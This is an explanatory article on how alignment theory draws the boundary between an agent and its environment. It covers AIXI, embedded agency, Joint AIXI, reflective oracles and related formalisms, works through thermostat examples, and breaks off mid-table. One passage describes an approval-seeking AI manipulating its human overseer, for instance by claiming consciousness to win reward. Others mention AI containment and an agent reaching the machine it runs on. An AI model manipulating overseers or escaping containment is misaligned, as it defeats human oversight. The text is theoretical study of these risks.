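# The agent-environment boundary in alignment theory: assumed, derived or chosen

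## What the agent-environment boundary is and why a formal theory needs one

In economics, decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that makes choices, and its environment is everything outside it. The agent-environment boundary is whatever separates the two in a mathematical model. It usually consists of a few signals, which are the actions the agent sends out and the observations it receives. The boundary matters especially in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, because alignment theorists want to prove things about agents that are physical machines inside the world they act on. Such a machine has a casing, but it is far from obvious that the agent ends there. Some theorists assume the boundary at the start, some try to derive it from a description of the world that doesn't specify an agent, and some treat it as the modeller's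 choice.

A theory of choice needs some boundary between agent and environment because it has to compare actions, including actions the agent never takes. With a boundary in place, the theory can treat the environment as a function from actions to results and pick the action with the best result. Demski and Garrabrant's survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes what goes wrong when the agent is just another part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent may know its own behaviour. If it is certain that it will take the left-hand door, it gives the right-hand door probability zero, and the standard formula for the probability of an outcome given the right-hand door divides by zero.

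The boundary also matters in practice. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers often just assume a causal model of an agent, and that a wrong model can lead to mistakes in a safety analysis. Critch's essay *«Boundaries», Part 3a* lists eight alignment problems that a better definition of a boundary would help with. One is containment, which means confining an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through a few permitted channels. To check that a system is keeping to those channels, we must first say what is inside and what is outside.

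### Basic terms and a heated room

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback. At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. The observation is whatever information reaches the agent, and the reward is a number whose total over time the agent tries to make large. Together they form a percept. The history is the sequence of actions (a) and percepts (e) so far, written a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on the history. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, write the policy as a function from histories to probabilities over actions, and the environment as a function from a history and an action to probabilities over the next percept.

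The running example is a room with a heater. The room is either warm or cold, and a sensor reads its state correctly with probability 0.9. A controller stores the reading, and a switch turns the heater on if the stored value is "cold" and off if it is "warm". The heater affects whether the room is warm at the next step.

Two notions from probability theory also come up repeatedly. Variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, for someone who already knows Z, learning Y does not change the probabilities for X. In the heated room, the stored value and the room's temperature are conditionally independent given the reading, since the stored value is only a copy of it. Conditional mutual information measures how far two variables are from that condition. It is the average number of bits that Y gives about X once Z is known:

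I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(x, y, z) · log₂( p(x, y | z) / ( p(x | z) · p(y | z) ) )

The sum is over all values of the three variables, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. If warm and cold are equally likely, the stored value by itself gives about 0.53 bits of information about the room, out of a possible 1, but it adds none once the reading is known. If the room's heat could also disturb the controller's memory directly, the stored value would contain information about the room beyond what the reading provides, and the conditional mutual information would be above zero.

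### Three places to draw the agent

If the controller alone is the agent, its observation is the sensor's reading, its action is the value it passes to the switch, and its environment contains the sensor, the switch, the heater and the room. Its policy copies a symbol deterministically, calling for heat whenever the reading is "cold". Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* recommends a boundary much like this one. Its general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, so a robot's motors and sensors usually fall outside the agent, as do a person's muscles.

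If the agent also includes the sensor and the switch, it is what most people would call the thermostat. Its observation is the room's actual temperature, and its action is to turn the heater on or off. It regulates the temperature somewhat unreliably, heating a cold room with probability 0.9 and a warm room with probability 0.1. The physical system is the same, but the sensor's error is now part of the agent's policy instead of the environment's laws.

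That move changes how well the agent seems to perform. In a one-step example, the room is equally likely to be warm or cold, and the reward is 1 for heating a cold room or leaving a warm one alone. The device earns 0.9 on average wherever the boundary goes. If the agent is only the controller, its policy is optimal, because no policy could earn more from such readings. The whole thermostat could in principle earn 1, so its policy is flawed. It is easy to place the boundary without noticing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, introduces policies with a thermostat that turns the heater on with probability 1 below 70°F and with probability 0 otherwise. The formula takes the temperature itself as its input, with no fallible sensor in between.

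The same ambiguity arises in working systems. Programs that learn to play Atari games usually shrink the screen image before a neural network processes it, and Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that the shrinking can count as part of the agent or part of the environment. Many standard learning algorithms behave the same either way, but the choice changes the optimal value function they supposedly approximate, and it can change what a theorem guarantees. Jiang constructs a tiny problem with one available action and two equally common situations, which give rewards of 1 and 0. If a learner cannot tell the situations apart, the problem can also be described as a single situation with a random reward averaging 0.5. For the same learner and the same data, a standard bound guarantees a value of 0.5 under the single-situation description but only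 −0.5 under the two-situation description.

The boundary can also enclose both the thermostat and the people who designed it. Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent, roughly, if it would adapt its policy when its actions came to affect the world differently. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a unit that cools. An existing thermostat would still switch the unit on in a cold room, so it is not an agent by this definition. Designers who knew about the replacement would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. This larger agent chooses a control rule, so "heat when cold", which was the policy of the smaller candidates, is one of its possible actions. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to machine learning and conclude that in most cases the training process counts as an agent and the finished, frozen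 policy does not. Whether a trained AI system has goals therefore depends on whether "the system" includes its training.

### Four questions in one word

Arguments about "the boundary" often conflate four questions that have separate answers. The split below is meant for comparing formalisms, and no single author in this literature divides the questions in quite this way.

Placement is the question of which variables or states count as the agent's own. The three versions of the heated room differ in placement, and this changes what the agent receives and sends out. Sutton and Barto give the example of a driver, whose actions could be movements of the wheel and pedals, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go. They ask readers, as an exercise, whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the choice is free.

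The interface is the set of variables through which agent and environment affect each other, divided into actions and observations. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it as a pair of sets, with at least two actions and at least one observation, and then defines an agent as any function from histories to probabilities over actions. This definition fully specifies the interface but not which pieces of matter carry out the function. Conversely, someone may be sure that the whole thermostat is the agent but undecided about whether the faint warmth of its circuits counts as one of its actions. The wiki entry *Agent* accordingly lists a boundary and input/output channels as separate parts of an agent's structure.

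Independence is the assumption that the agent's policy and the environment's laws are separate, and that neither is evidence about the other. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) express this by setting the prior weight on a policy and an environment together equal to the product of their individual weights. The assumption fails easily in practice. If the flat next door has a thermostat from the same production line, and heat from that flat comes through the wall, then the neighbouring heater is part of the first thermostat's environment. Yet the first thermostat's policy is good evidence about how that heater behaves. Meulemans and colleagues call agents "decoupled" if they treat their policy as separate from the world they make predictions about. Older texts call such agents "dualistic" or "Cartesian". An embedded agent, by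 contrast, models itself as part of that world.

Fixing the interface between agent and environment does not settle whether the two are independent. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) define three models over a single interface: one predicts observations from actions, another predicts actions from observations, and the third predicts the whole exchange as a single process. These models can differ greatly in size. In the paper's example, a controller with three memory states acts on an environment with two hidden states. The model of the whole exchange needs finitely many states, but the environment model needs infinitely many, because it has to cover arbitrarily long runs of an action that this controller never repeats for long.

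Persistence is the assumption that nothing in the environment can alter or destroy the agent's decision procedure. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, gives two ways it can fail: an agent eats a mushroom that changes how it thinks, or drops an anvil on its own head. In the heated room, the heater might melt the controller. Persistence and independence can fail separately. The thermostat next door violates independence without threatening the controller's circuits, while a heater hot enough to melt the controller violates persistence but need not share its design or behavior. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, assumes persistence by treating its own policy as something no event in the environment can overwrite.

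### Assumed, derived or chosen

A theorist can assume, derive or choose an answer to each of these questions. Assuming an answer means writing it into the definitions and reasoning from there. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, for example, explicitly assumes a Cartesian boundary between agent and environment at the start of its analysis.

Deriving the boundary means starting from a description of the world in which nothing is labelled an agent, and giving a test or procedure that finds one. Kenton and colleagues do this with causal experiments. Others look for a Markov blanket, a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside and outside independent of each other. This approach is attractive because two researchers with the same data should find the same agent, whatever they expected.

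An answer is chosen when the modeller supplies it and other answers would be equally legitimate. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency depends on prior commitments of this kind, including where to put the boundary. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) makes the boundary part of the specification of an experiment, along with the scale of observation. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, supply an algebra for comparing descriptions of what an agent can do.

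Assuming a boundary is easy to confuse with choosing one, since a person supplies it in both cases. But when the boundary is a choice, the theory can represent the alternatives and show what changes between them, as Jiang does with the shrunken screen. A theory that assumes its boundary has no second one to compare it with.

A single formalism may assume one aspect of the boundary and choose or derive another. Sutton and Barto treat the boundary's placement as a choice that can vary with the purpose. They assume independence, because their function for the environment's dynamics takes a state and an action as inputs but not the agent's policy. Meulemans and colleagues assume the interface, with fixed sets of actions and percepts, but derive their answer about independence by proving that an agent whose starting beliefs favour simple worlds will always find some mutual information between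 its policy and its environment.

Alignment theorists use several kinds of mathematics, including probability distributions over histories, conditional independence, causal graphs and the algebra of frames, and results in one are hard to combine with results in another. This may be because theorists disagree about the boundary, and so about what an agent is. If so, formalisms with the same answers to the four questions should translate into each other fairly easily, and a failed translation should break down at a question on which the two sides differ. Another possibility is that the tools are incompatible because their inventors built them for different jobs, and would be so even if everyone agreed on what an agent is.

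## The boundary as a starting assumption: histories, policies and AIXI

The theory of AIXI is the most fully developed theory that assumes the boundary. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) asks what an agent should do in an unknown environment if computing power were unlimited, and AIXI is his answer. No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly, so theorists use it as an upper limit. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe it as the best understood limit of machine intelligence.

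### Histories, environments and policies

The construction starts with a finite set of actions and a finite set of percepts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions move motors and send data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. Because the sets are finite, only a finite amount of information crosses the boundary at each step.

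As before, the environment (written ν) gives probabilities for the next percept, and the policy (written π) gives them for the next action. Either can depend on the whole history, so a room whose heater wears out after a hundred uses is as legitimate as one that never changes. The two rules take turns, and together they fix the probability of any history:

P(a₁e₁a₂e₂…) = π(a₁) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · …

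One group of factors belongs to the policy and the other to the environment. Theorists write the environment's group with a double bar, as ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ). This is the probability that the environment produces these percepts if it receives these actions. Leike warns that it is not an ordinary conditional probability, because the environment is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts. It has a value for every action, including actions the policy never takes. An ordinary conditional probability would be undefined for those actions because its condition would have probability zero, which is how the agent that was certain of the left-hand door ended up dividing by zero.

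### AIXI's choice of action

AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it considers every computable one. Leike defends this range by noting that current quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and that nothing suggests the physical universe is not. Each environment program q gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Adding up the weights gives the mixture ξ, which is AIXI's forecast:

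ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q that output e₁…eₜ when they receive a₁…aₜ

If the agent's life ends at step m, its action at step k is

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

*Intuitive Explanation of AIXI* suggests reading the formula from right to left. The factor ξ is the total weight of the programs that fit the whole sequence. AIXI learns because programs that have already predicted a wrong percept contribute nothing to ξ. The bracket holds the rewards from now until the end. Each Σ sums over the possible values of a percept that has not yet arrived, and each max picks the best action at a later step, given the percepts that will have arrived by then. The argmax at the front returns the best action instead of its value.

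### Two steps in the heated room

Suppose a technician has installed a unit in the room, and the controller does not know whether it heats or cools. For simplicity, the sensor is perfect, the room returns to cold between steps, and only two programs are possible. A warm room is worth 1, saving electricity by leaving the unit off is worth 0.4, and cooling a cold room is worth 0.

| Program | Length | Weight | Percept after "on" | Percept after "off" |
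|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unit heats | 4 bits | 1/16 | warm, reward 1 | cold, reward 0.4 |
| The unit cools | 3 bits | 1/8 | cold, reward 0 | cold, reward 0.4 |

With two steps left, taking "on" as the first action can lead to two outcomes. If the room turns warm, only the heating program fits the history. The best second action is then "on" again, for a total reward of 2, which contributes 2 × 1/16 = 0.125. If the room stays cold, only the cooling program fits. The best second action is then "off", for a total reward of 0.4, which contributes 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.05. The value of "on" is the sum, 0.175.

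If the first action is "off", both programs predict the same percept, so both remain possible and the agent learns nothing. A second "off" then gives 0.8 × 3/16 = 0.15, and a second "on" gives 1.4 × 1/16 + 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.1375. The max takes the larger figure, so starting with "off" is worth 0.15. This is less than the value of starting with "on", so AIXI turns the unit on. Dividing both values by the total weight of 3/16 gives expected rewards of about 0.93 for "on" and 0.80 for "off".

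An agent that looked only one step ahead would have chosen "off", because "on" has an expected immediate reward of only 1/3. AIXI chooses "on" despite the lower immediate reward because the result will help it choose at the second step. As Genewein and colleagues point out, the formula needs no separate bonus for exploring. If the room stays cold, only the cooling program is left at the second step. "On" is then worth 0 and "off" is worth 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.05, so AIXI turns the unit off.

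### Where the boundary enters

Hutter pictures the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. One shared tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and another carries percepts back. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access.

The interface consists of the two sets of symbols and the two shared tapes. In the example, the symbols are "on", "off" and three percepts, and nothing else passes between the agent and the environment.

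Someone places the boundary earlier, when deciding what the symbols stand for. In Hutter's picture, the agent is whatever sits on its side of the tapes, but the mathematics does not specify which physical system that is. The table above could describe either a controller that sends a signal to a switch or a whole thermostat that acts on the room directly.

The double bar introduces an independence assumption. Each program receives the actions as free input, so its weight does not depend on which action the agent is about to take. Suppose the technician fits heaters only in flats whose controllers try "on" first. Choosing "on" would then be good evidence of a heater, but AIXI's odds would stay at two to one in favour of cooling until the first percept arrived. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) makes the same assumption in its definition of a history's likelihood,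 which conditions on the actions and leaves out the probabilities the policy gives them.

Persistence is implicit in the later max operations. When AIXI evaluates "on", it assumes its second action will be the best one available. Some programs describe rooms where "on" ends in disaster. The rewards might be zero afterwards, or the percepts might stop, which Wyeth and Hutter allow for in their definitions by letting probabilities sum to less than one. A program can also describe a switch that stops responding to the controller. But no program can describe a room where "on" changes the agent's rule for choosing actions, because that rule is the max, which is not part of any program.

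### What the assumption makes possible

With the boundary in place, a theorist can hold the environment fixed and vary the policy. The value of a policy in an environment is the reward an agent can expect from following it there, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest value. Regret is the difference between the rewards an agent collected and those it would have collected by following the optimal policy in the same environment. If changing the policy also changed the environment's laws, "the best policy for this environment" would no longer be well defined. Leike notes that an optimal policy exists for every environment, provided the sets of actions and percepts are finite, rewards are bounded and the agent discounts the future enough for its total reward to be finite.

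Learning also becomes easier to analyse. When an agent compares two candidate environments after some history, the policy's factors are the same for both and cancel out, so only the environments' predictions affect the odds, whatever the agent's policy. Leike uses this framework to prove results about Thompson sampling, a method that repeatedly draws an environment at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts as if it were the true one. In environments that let the agent recover from its mistakes, the method's average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

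A definition of optimality does not guarantee good behaviour. AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, and the weights depend on the programming language used to measure the programs' lengths. Suppose that in another language the heating program takes 6 bits instead of 4. The odds against heating are now eight to one, and the expected reward for trying "on" falls to about 0.58, against 0.80 for "off". The agent leaves the unit off at both steps and never finds out that it heats. Leike proves much worse cases, in which a badly chosen prior makes AIXI misbehave drastically, and concludes that its claim to optimality is subjective. These proofs are possible only because the formalism defines failure precisely. *Responses to All Criticisms of AIXI*, an essay in defence of the theory, replies that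 any prior encodes some knowledge and that refusing a risky experiment can be reasonable. That seems right, but accepting it means giving up the early hope of an agent that is best without qualification.

The formalism also leaves the inside of the agent open. A policy can come from a planner, a neural network or a lookup table. Until recently, every agent that theorists had proved optimal in this general setting worked by modelling its environment. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) present an agent that doesn't model its environment but predicts the total reward it will go on to collect after each available action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally chooses at random. They prove that its value eventually comes within any chosen margin of the optimum, provided that its initial hypotheses include the correct predictions of its own future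 rewards. They use the same definitions of policy, environment and value as AIXI, so the result is directly comparable with those for AIXI, even though the two agents work quite differently inside.

Many engineered systems have channels like these. Leike considers the assumption accurate for programs that play chess, Go or video games. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) train language models to operate smartphones. They begin by defining an interface, a history, an agent and an environment much as above. The observations are screenshots and task instructions, and the actions are mostly clicks and drags. The phone is a separate device in the cloud, so persistence is also a fair assumption unless something on the phone gives access to the machine that runs the model.

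Even here, someone has to decide where the boundary goes. Beechey and colleagues treat the model's generated text as internal reasoning and use a small parser to extract the command that counts as the action. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses the same kind of policy but describes the actions as mainly the generated text itself. The same chain of reasoning is therefore inside the agent on the first account and part of its output on the second. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) also starts from finite sets and histories. It inserts a conversion step between what the environment emits and what the agent observes, and assigns that step to the environment.

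### The case against an agent outside the world

*Embedded Agency* presents its objection through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and since he is not in the game, he never has to think about himself. Emmy is part of the real world, which she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material. Demski and Garrabrant say that AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, but that we need a theory of agents like Emmy.

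Emmy is too small to store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about a world that contains her, but the standard learning guarantees assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. AIXI has a similar problem despite its unlimited computing power. Its hypotheses are all computable and AIXI is not, so none of them contains AIXI or another agent like it. Emmy's world may also contain copies of her, in which case it is unclear which effects count as coming through her own output channel. And since she consists of parts, she can improve or damage her own decision-making process, whereas Alexei can treat his as indivisible.

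Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show that removing the boundary is harder than pointing out its faults. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would lead to. If it found a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", it would take the $5, which makes the first half true. The second half would also be true, because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic any "if" statement with a false condition is true. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and the agent can prove this in its own logic. By Löb's theorem, if a logical system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. With enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

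In the five-and-ten problem, AIXI would take the $10, because its environment is a function with a separate output for each action. The problem is therefore as much an argument for the boundary as against it.

The complaint about size is an objection to AIXI's guarantees, but not to histories and policies as such. Beechey and colleagues deliberately put their phone agent in a world far more complex than itself, and the same definitions still apply. The complaints about copies and self-damage are more serious because they concern independence and persistence, which are built into the formula.

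### The defenders' replies

*Responses to All Criticisms of AIXI* grants that AIXI is not embedded and that this is unrealistic for a robot, but its main reply is that the flaw may matter little in practice. It argues that people believed for thousands of years that their minds were separate from the physical world, and they mostly survived. Evolution seems to have patched the problem by giving them pain. The usual training of language models doesn't address embeddedness either, yet many people expect these models to become generally intelligent. The essay argues that some small modification of AIXI will probably be enough, and mentions versions that predict their own actions.

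The comparison with people shows that an agent can act well with a mistaken theory of itself, but it is less helpful for proving that an agent is safe. Pain works because nerves run through the body it protects. A designer who gives a machine a substitute for pain has to know which hardware to protect, and so has to decide by hand where the agent's boundary lies.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that an agent built on AIXI's principles would learn physics and notice that the computer it runs on explains its actions. It might then conclude that its choices make no difference, and behave erratically. The essay answers that AIXI doesn't need to explain its actions, because every environment program receives them as free input. If its motors sometimes failed to carry out its choices, it would learn that the environment can interfere with them. This is a good answer, but it relies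 on the independence assumption. AIXI avoids concluding that its choices make no difference because it cannot consider the hypothesis that physics produces them.

The essay does agree that studying AIXI teaches us nothing about self-improvement, though it doubts that this matters for systems below human level. It considers environments that read an agent's source code too rare to build a theory around. That may be fair for people, but it is less convincing for software, which anyone with access can copy and inspect. The essay's best point is that critics usually state AIXI's failures informally, whereas a proof of exactly when and why AIXI fails would be informative about any agent that shares its assumptions.

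### A boundary assumed for safety analysis

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* assumes the boundary for a different reason. It aims to compare the safety of agents that want different kinds of things, and these kinds would be hard to tell apart without a boundary. In its model, four maps connect environmental states, observations, internal states and actions in a loop. The agent observes the environment, turns the observation into an internal state, decides on an action and executes it, which changes the environment. Unlike AIXI's formalism, this model describes what happens inside the agent.

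An agent can then value any of the four types or one of the maps. Suppose an AI system seeks a human overseer's approval. If it picks the action that will get the most approval, it has a reason to manipulate the overseer, for instance by persuading them that it is conscious and deserves reward. If it instead tries to implement the decision rule the overseer would approve of most, it has no direct reason to tamper, although it might still settle on a rule that only looks safe.

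Behaviour alone usually cannot show which kind of agent a system is. In the essay's example of a thermostat, each reading produces exactly one internal state, so "it wants a certain reading" and "it wants a certain internal state" describe the device equally well. The distinctions have to come from how the agent represents itself, which makes assuming a boundary risky. The essay states that "Cartesian boundaries are not real" and considers what might happen if an agent found this out. If the agent came to regard the whole universe as itself, valuing its own internal states would amount to valuing states of the world, and the safety properties that depended on the difference would be lost.

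## Keeping the interface but placing the agent inside the world

A theorist who doubts AIXI's boundary can keep part of it. The history can still alternate between actions and percepts, while the agent stops treating its own actions as input from outside the world. It then has to predict its actions as well as its percepts, and the action it is about to take can become evidence about the world it lives in.

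### One distribution over the whole history

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that receive actions and output percepts. The alternative is a program that outputs both, writing the whole history a₁e₁a₂e₂… by itself. Wyeth and Hutter move between the two kinds of hypothesis with a pair of maps. The map "dual" takes a policy and an environment and multiplies their factors together, which gives the probability of any history. The map "env" takes any distribution P over histories and keeps only the factors for the percepts:

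env(P)(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = P(e₁ | a₁) · P(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · … · P(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ)

These are ordinary conditional probabilities, so the map works only if P gives every history a nonzero probability. Otherwise it requires dividing by zero, as in the example of the two doors.

For a single policy and environment, "env" recovers the environment. For a mixture of many pairs, the result depends on the weights. If the weights make policy and environment independent, "env" returns AIXI's mixture up to a constant factor, and the agent learns nothing about its environment from its own choice of action. With other weights, it can learn a lot from that choice.

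Suppose the technician mostly installs heaters where the controller tries "on" first. The agent gives weight 1/3 to the hypothesis that the unit heats and the controller starts with "on" with probability 0.9, and weight 2/3 to the hypothesis that the unit cools and the controller starts with "on" with probability 0.1. Multiplying each weight by the probability of "on" gives 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3 and 2/3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.067, so given that action, the unit is about 82% likely to heat. With one step left and the same rewards as before, an agent that counts its action as evidence turns the unit on. AIXI keeps the probability at 33% and leaves the unit off.

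Joint AIXI reasons like this over a much larger set of hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter start from Solomonoff's universal distribution, a mixture of every distribution over strings that a program can approximate from below. They apply "env" to the whole mixture and define Joint AIXI as the agent that plans optimally against the result. They call this a kind of evidential decision theory, which favours the action an agent would be happiest to learn it had taken. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, so a causal theorist would object that the technician has already left and that pressing "on" cannot turn a cooler into a heater.

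If "env" is instead applied to each hypothesis before mixing, only percepts change the weights, so "on" leaves the odds at two to one for cooling. Wyeth and Hutter show that this mixture predicts at least as well as AIXI's and Joint AIXI's, up to a constant factor. Ortega's *Universal AI as Imitation* adopts a similar rule as a principle. Its hypotheses generate complete histories, but it treats actions as interventions, never as evidence. An agent can therefore have hypotheses that predict its actions without learning about the world from those actions.

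### An echo that Joint AIXI's forecasts can miss

Theorists had usually assumed without proof that a joint mixture would fail. Wyeth and Hutter test this assumption in one of the simplest possible environments. The agent chooses 0 or 1, receives no observation, and gets a reward equal to its action. AIXI's mixture includes this environment as a hypothesis, so the probability it gives to any sequence of rewards that match the actions never falls below the environment's prior weight. Its predictions therefore become accurate whatever the agent does.

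Joint AIXI has no such guarantee, because each of its hypotheses must predict the actions as well as the echoes, and loses weight when it predicts the actions badly. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that Joint AIXI's mixture gives to the run of correct echoes shrinks to zero. No program can generate such a sequence, because a slightly longer program would then generate the echoes as well, and the mixture would learn the whole history.

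Since some programs stop producing output, the mixture's probabilities can sum to less than one. The standard repair, normalisation, rescales them to sum to one. If the mixture gives 0.60 to the correct echo, 0.02 to the wrong one, and the other 0.38 to programs that have stopped producing output, the rescaled forecasts are about 0.97 and 0.03. After this change, the mixture learns every deterministic environment in the class, even when an adversary picks the actions. Together, the two theorems show that the original mixture fails in the echo case because it keeps too much probability on there being no further percept, not because it keeps predicting the wrong reward. Whether normalisation also helps with random environments is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

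Both theorems let an adversary choose the actions, so neither establishes how Joint AIXI would behave if deployed and choosing its own. It might never produce the troublesome sequence. The worst case is still natural to study, because Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses and so has no guarantee of predicting its own actions. But nobody has shown whether it acts well or badly in a reasonable environment, and the normalised version's accurate forecasts would not be enough to make its decisions good.

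### Reflective oracles and Self-AIXI

Reflective oracles address the problem of an agent that is missing from its own hypotheses. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduces the problem with the game of matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. If each player is a program that runs the other's code to predict its move, neither program ever finishes. If both could predict perfectly, whichever player was about to lose would always switch.

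An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult. A reflective oracle answers questions such as "does this machine output 1 with probability greater than p?", even about machines that consult the same oracle. A machine could ask whether it is more likely than not to output 1 and then do the opposite, so any fixed answer would be wrong. To avoid this, the oracle answers at random when the true probability is exactly p. In this example it says yes half the time, so the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is consistent with the oracle answering at random.

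An agent can then decide by asking the oracle one question. Suppose action 0 pays $20, with utility 1, and action 1 pays $15, with utility 0.75. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375 and asks whether this probability is more than one half. The oracle answers no, so the agent takes action 0. The same method works when the payoffs depend on other agents that are consulting the oracle, and the description of the world doesn't need to treat these agents differently from anything else. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could gain by changing only its own policy. In matching pennies, the oracle provides the players' randomness.

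Reflective AIXI is AIXI with environments that can consult such an oracle. Unlike ordinary AIXI's hypotheses, its hypotheses can therefore include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses these oracles to build a class of policies that contains every computable policy and the best responses to beliefs about that class. It shows that agents using Thompson sampling in an unknown computable game come close to a Nash equilibrium. Some reflective oracles are also limit-computable, meaning that a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, though it can't indicate when they have settled. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI underappreciated for this reason, but it still needs unlimited computing power.

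Catt, Grau and colleagues (2023) introduced Self-AIXI, which is designed to reduce the computation AIXI needs for planning. It predicts its own later actions and maximises only over the current one. Its predictions may be poor at first, so it starts by improving on a poor policy. As it observes these improvements, it learns to predict them, and one more step of improvement then amounts to planning two steps ahead, then three. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, provided that its beliefs about its own policy cover the policy it really follows. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct such beliefs.

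Self-AIXI models itself, but it still assumes that its policy and its environment are independent. It keeps one set of beliefs about its policy, which it updates on actions, and another about its environment, which it updates on percepts. If it noticed that it tended to press "on", it would update its beliefs about itself but not about the technician. Reflective AIXI also assumes independence, because its enlarged hypotheses still take its actions as free input.

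### Beliefs about universes

Meulemans and colleagues give the agent one set of beliefs about what they call universes. A universe generates both the agent's actions and its percepts, and may contain other agents. After each action and each percept, the agent updates the weight it gives to each universe. The agent's forecast of its own actions is its self-model, and its forecast of percepts given actions is its environment model.

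For the forecasts to become accurate, the beliefs must contain a grain of truth, meaning that for some constant c above zero, the agent's mixture gives every history at least c times its probability in the true universe. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, whose policy depends on its beliefs. Adding a missing policy to the hypotheses may change the agent's policy, and the new one may be missing too. With two such agents, fixing one agent's hypotheses can undo a fix to the other's.

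Meulemans and colleagues meet the condition with reflective oracles and with their own device, the reflective universal inductor. A reflective oracle answers questions about single machines, while the inductor answers them about the agent's whole mixture of beliefs. The inductor also leaves out programs that have stopped producing output, whereas a reflective oracle may assign their lost probability to any output. With the inductor, however, all the agents must share one prior and can plan only a finite number of steps ahead. The resulting theory, embedded universal predictive intelligence, covers every computable universe as well as universes that contain the agents themselves.

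What separates these agents from AIXI is the weight w on a policy π and an environment ν together. Meulemans and colleagues define the functional similarity of the pair as

S(π, ν) = log₂( w(π, ν) / ( w(π) · w(ν) ) )

The average of S over all pairs is the mutual information between policy and environment. (The base of the logarithm is unspecified; base 2 gives bits.) If S is zero for every pair, the embedded agent behaves exactly like a decoupled one. S can be positive because two agents came from the same training process or found the same solution to a similar task. Meulemans and colleagues admit that a prior could also link policies to environments for no good reason, and the formula would not distinguish that link from the others.

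### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Two copies of a program play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 3 and the other receives 0.

A decoupled agent treats the other player's move as independent of its own. If it expects cooperation with probability q, cooperating earns 2q on average and defecting earns 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. Defecting is better by 1 whatever q is, so two decoupled copies both defect and receive 1 each.

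An embedded agent may suspect that it is playing against a copy of itself. Let α be its prior probability for this, and suppose that otherwise the opponent's policy is drawn independently from a population in which half the policies cooperate. The opponent then cooperates with probability α + (1 − α)/2 if the agent cooperates, and (1 − α)/2 if the agent defects.

| Probability that the opponent is a copy | Average reward for cooperating | Average reward for defecting | Mutual information between the policies |
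|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 bits |
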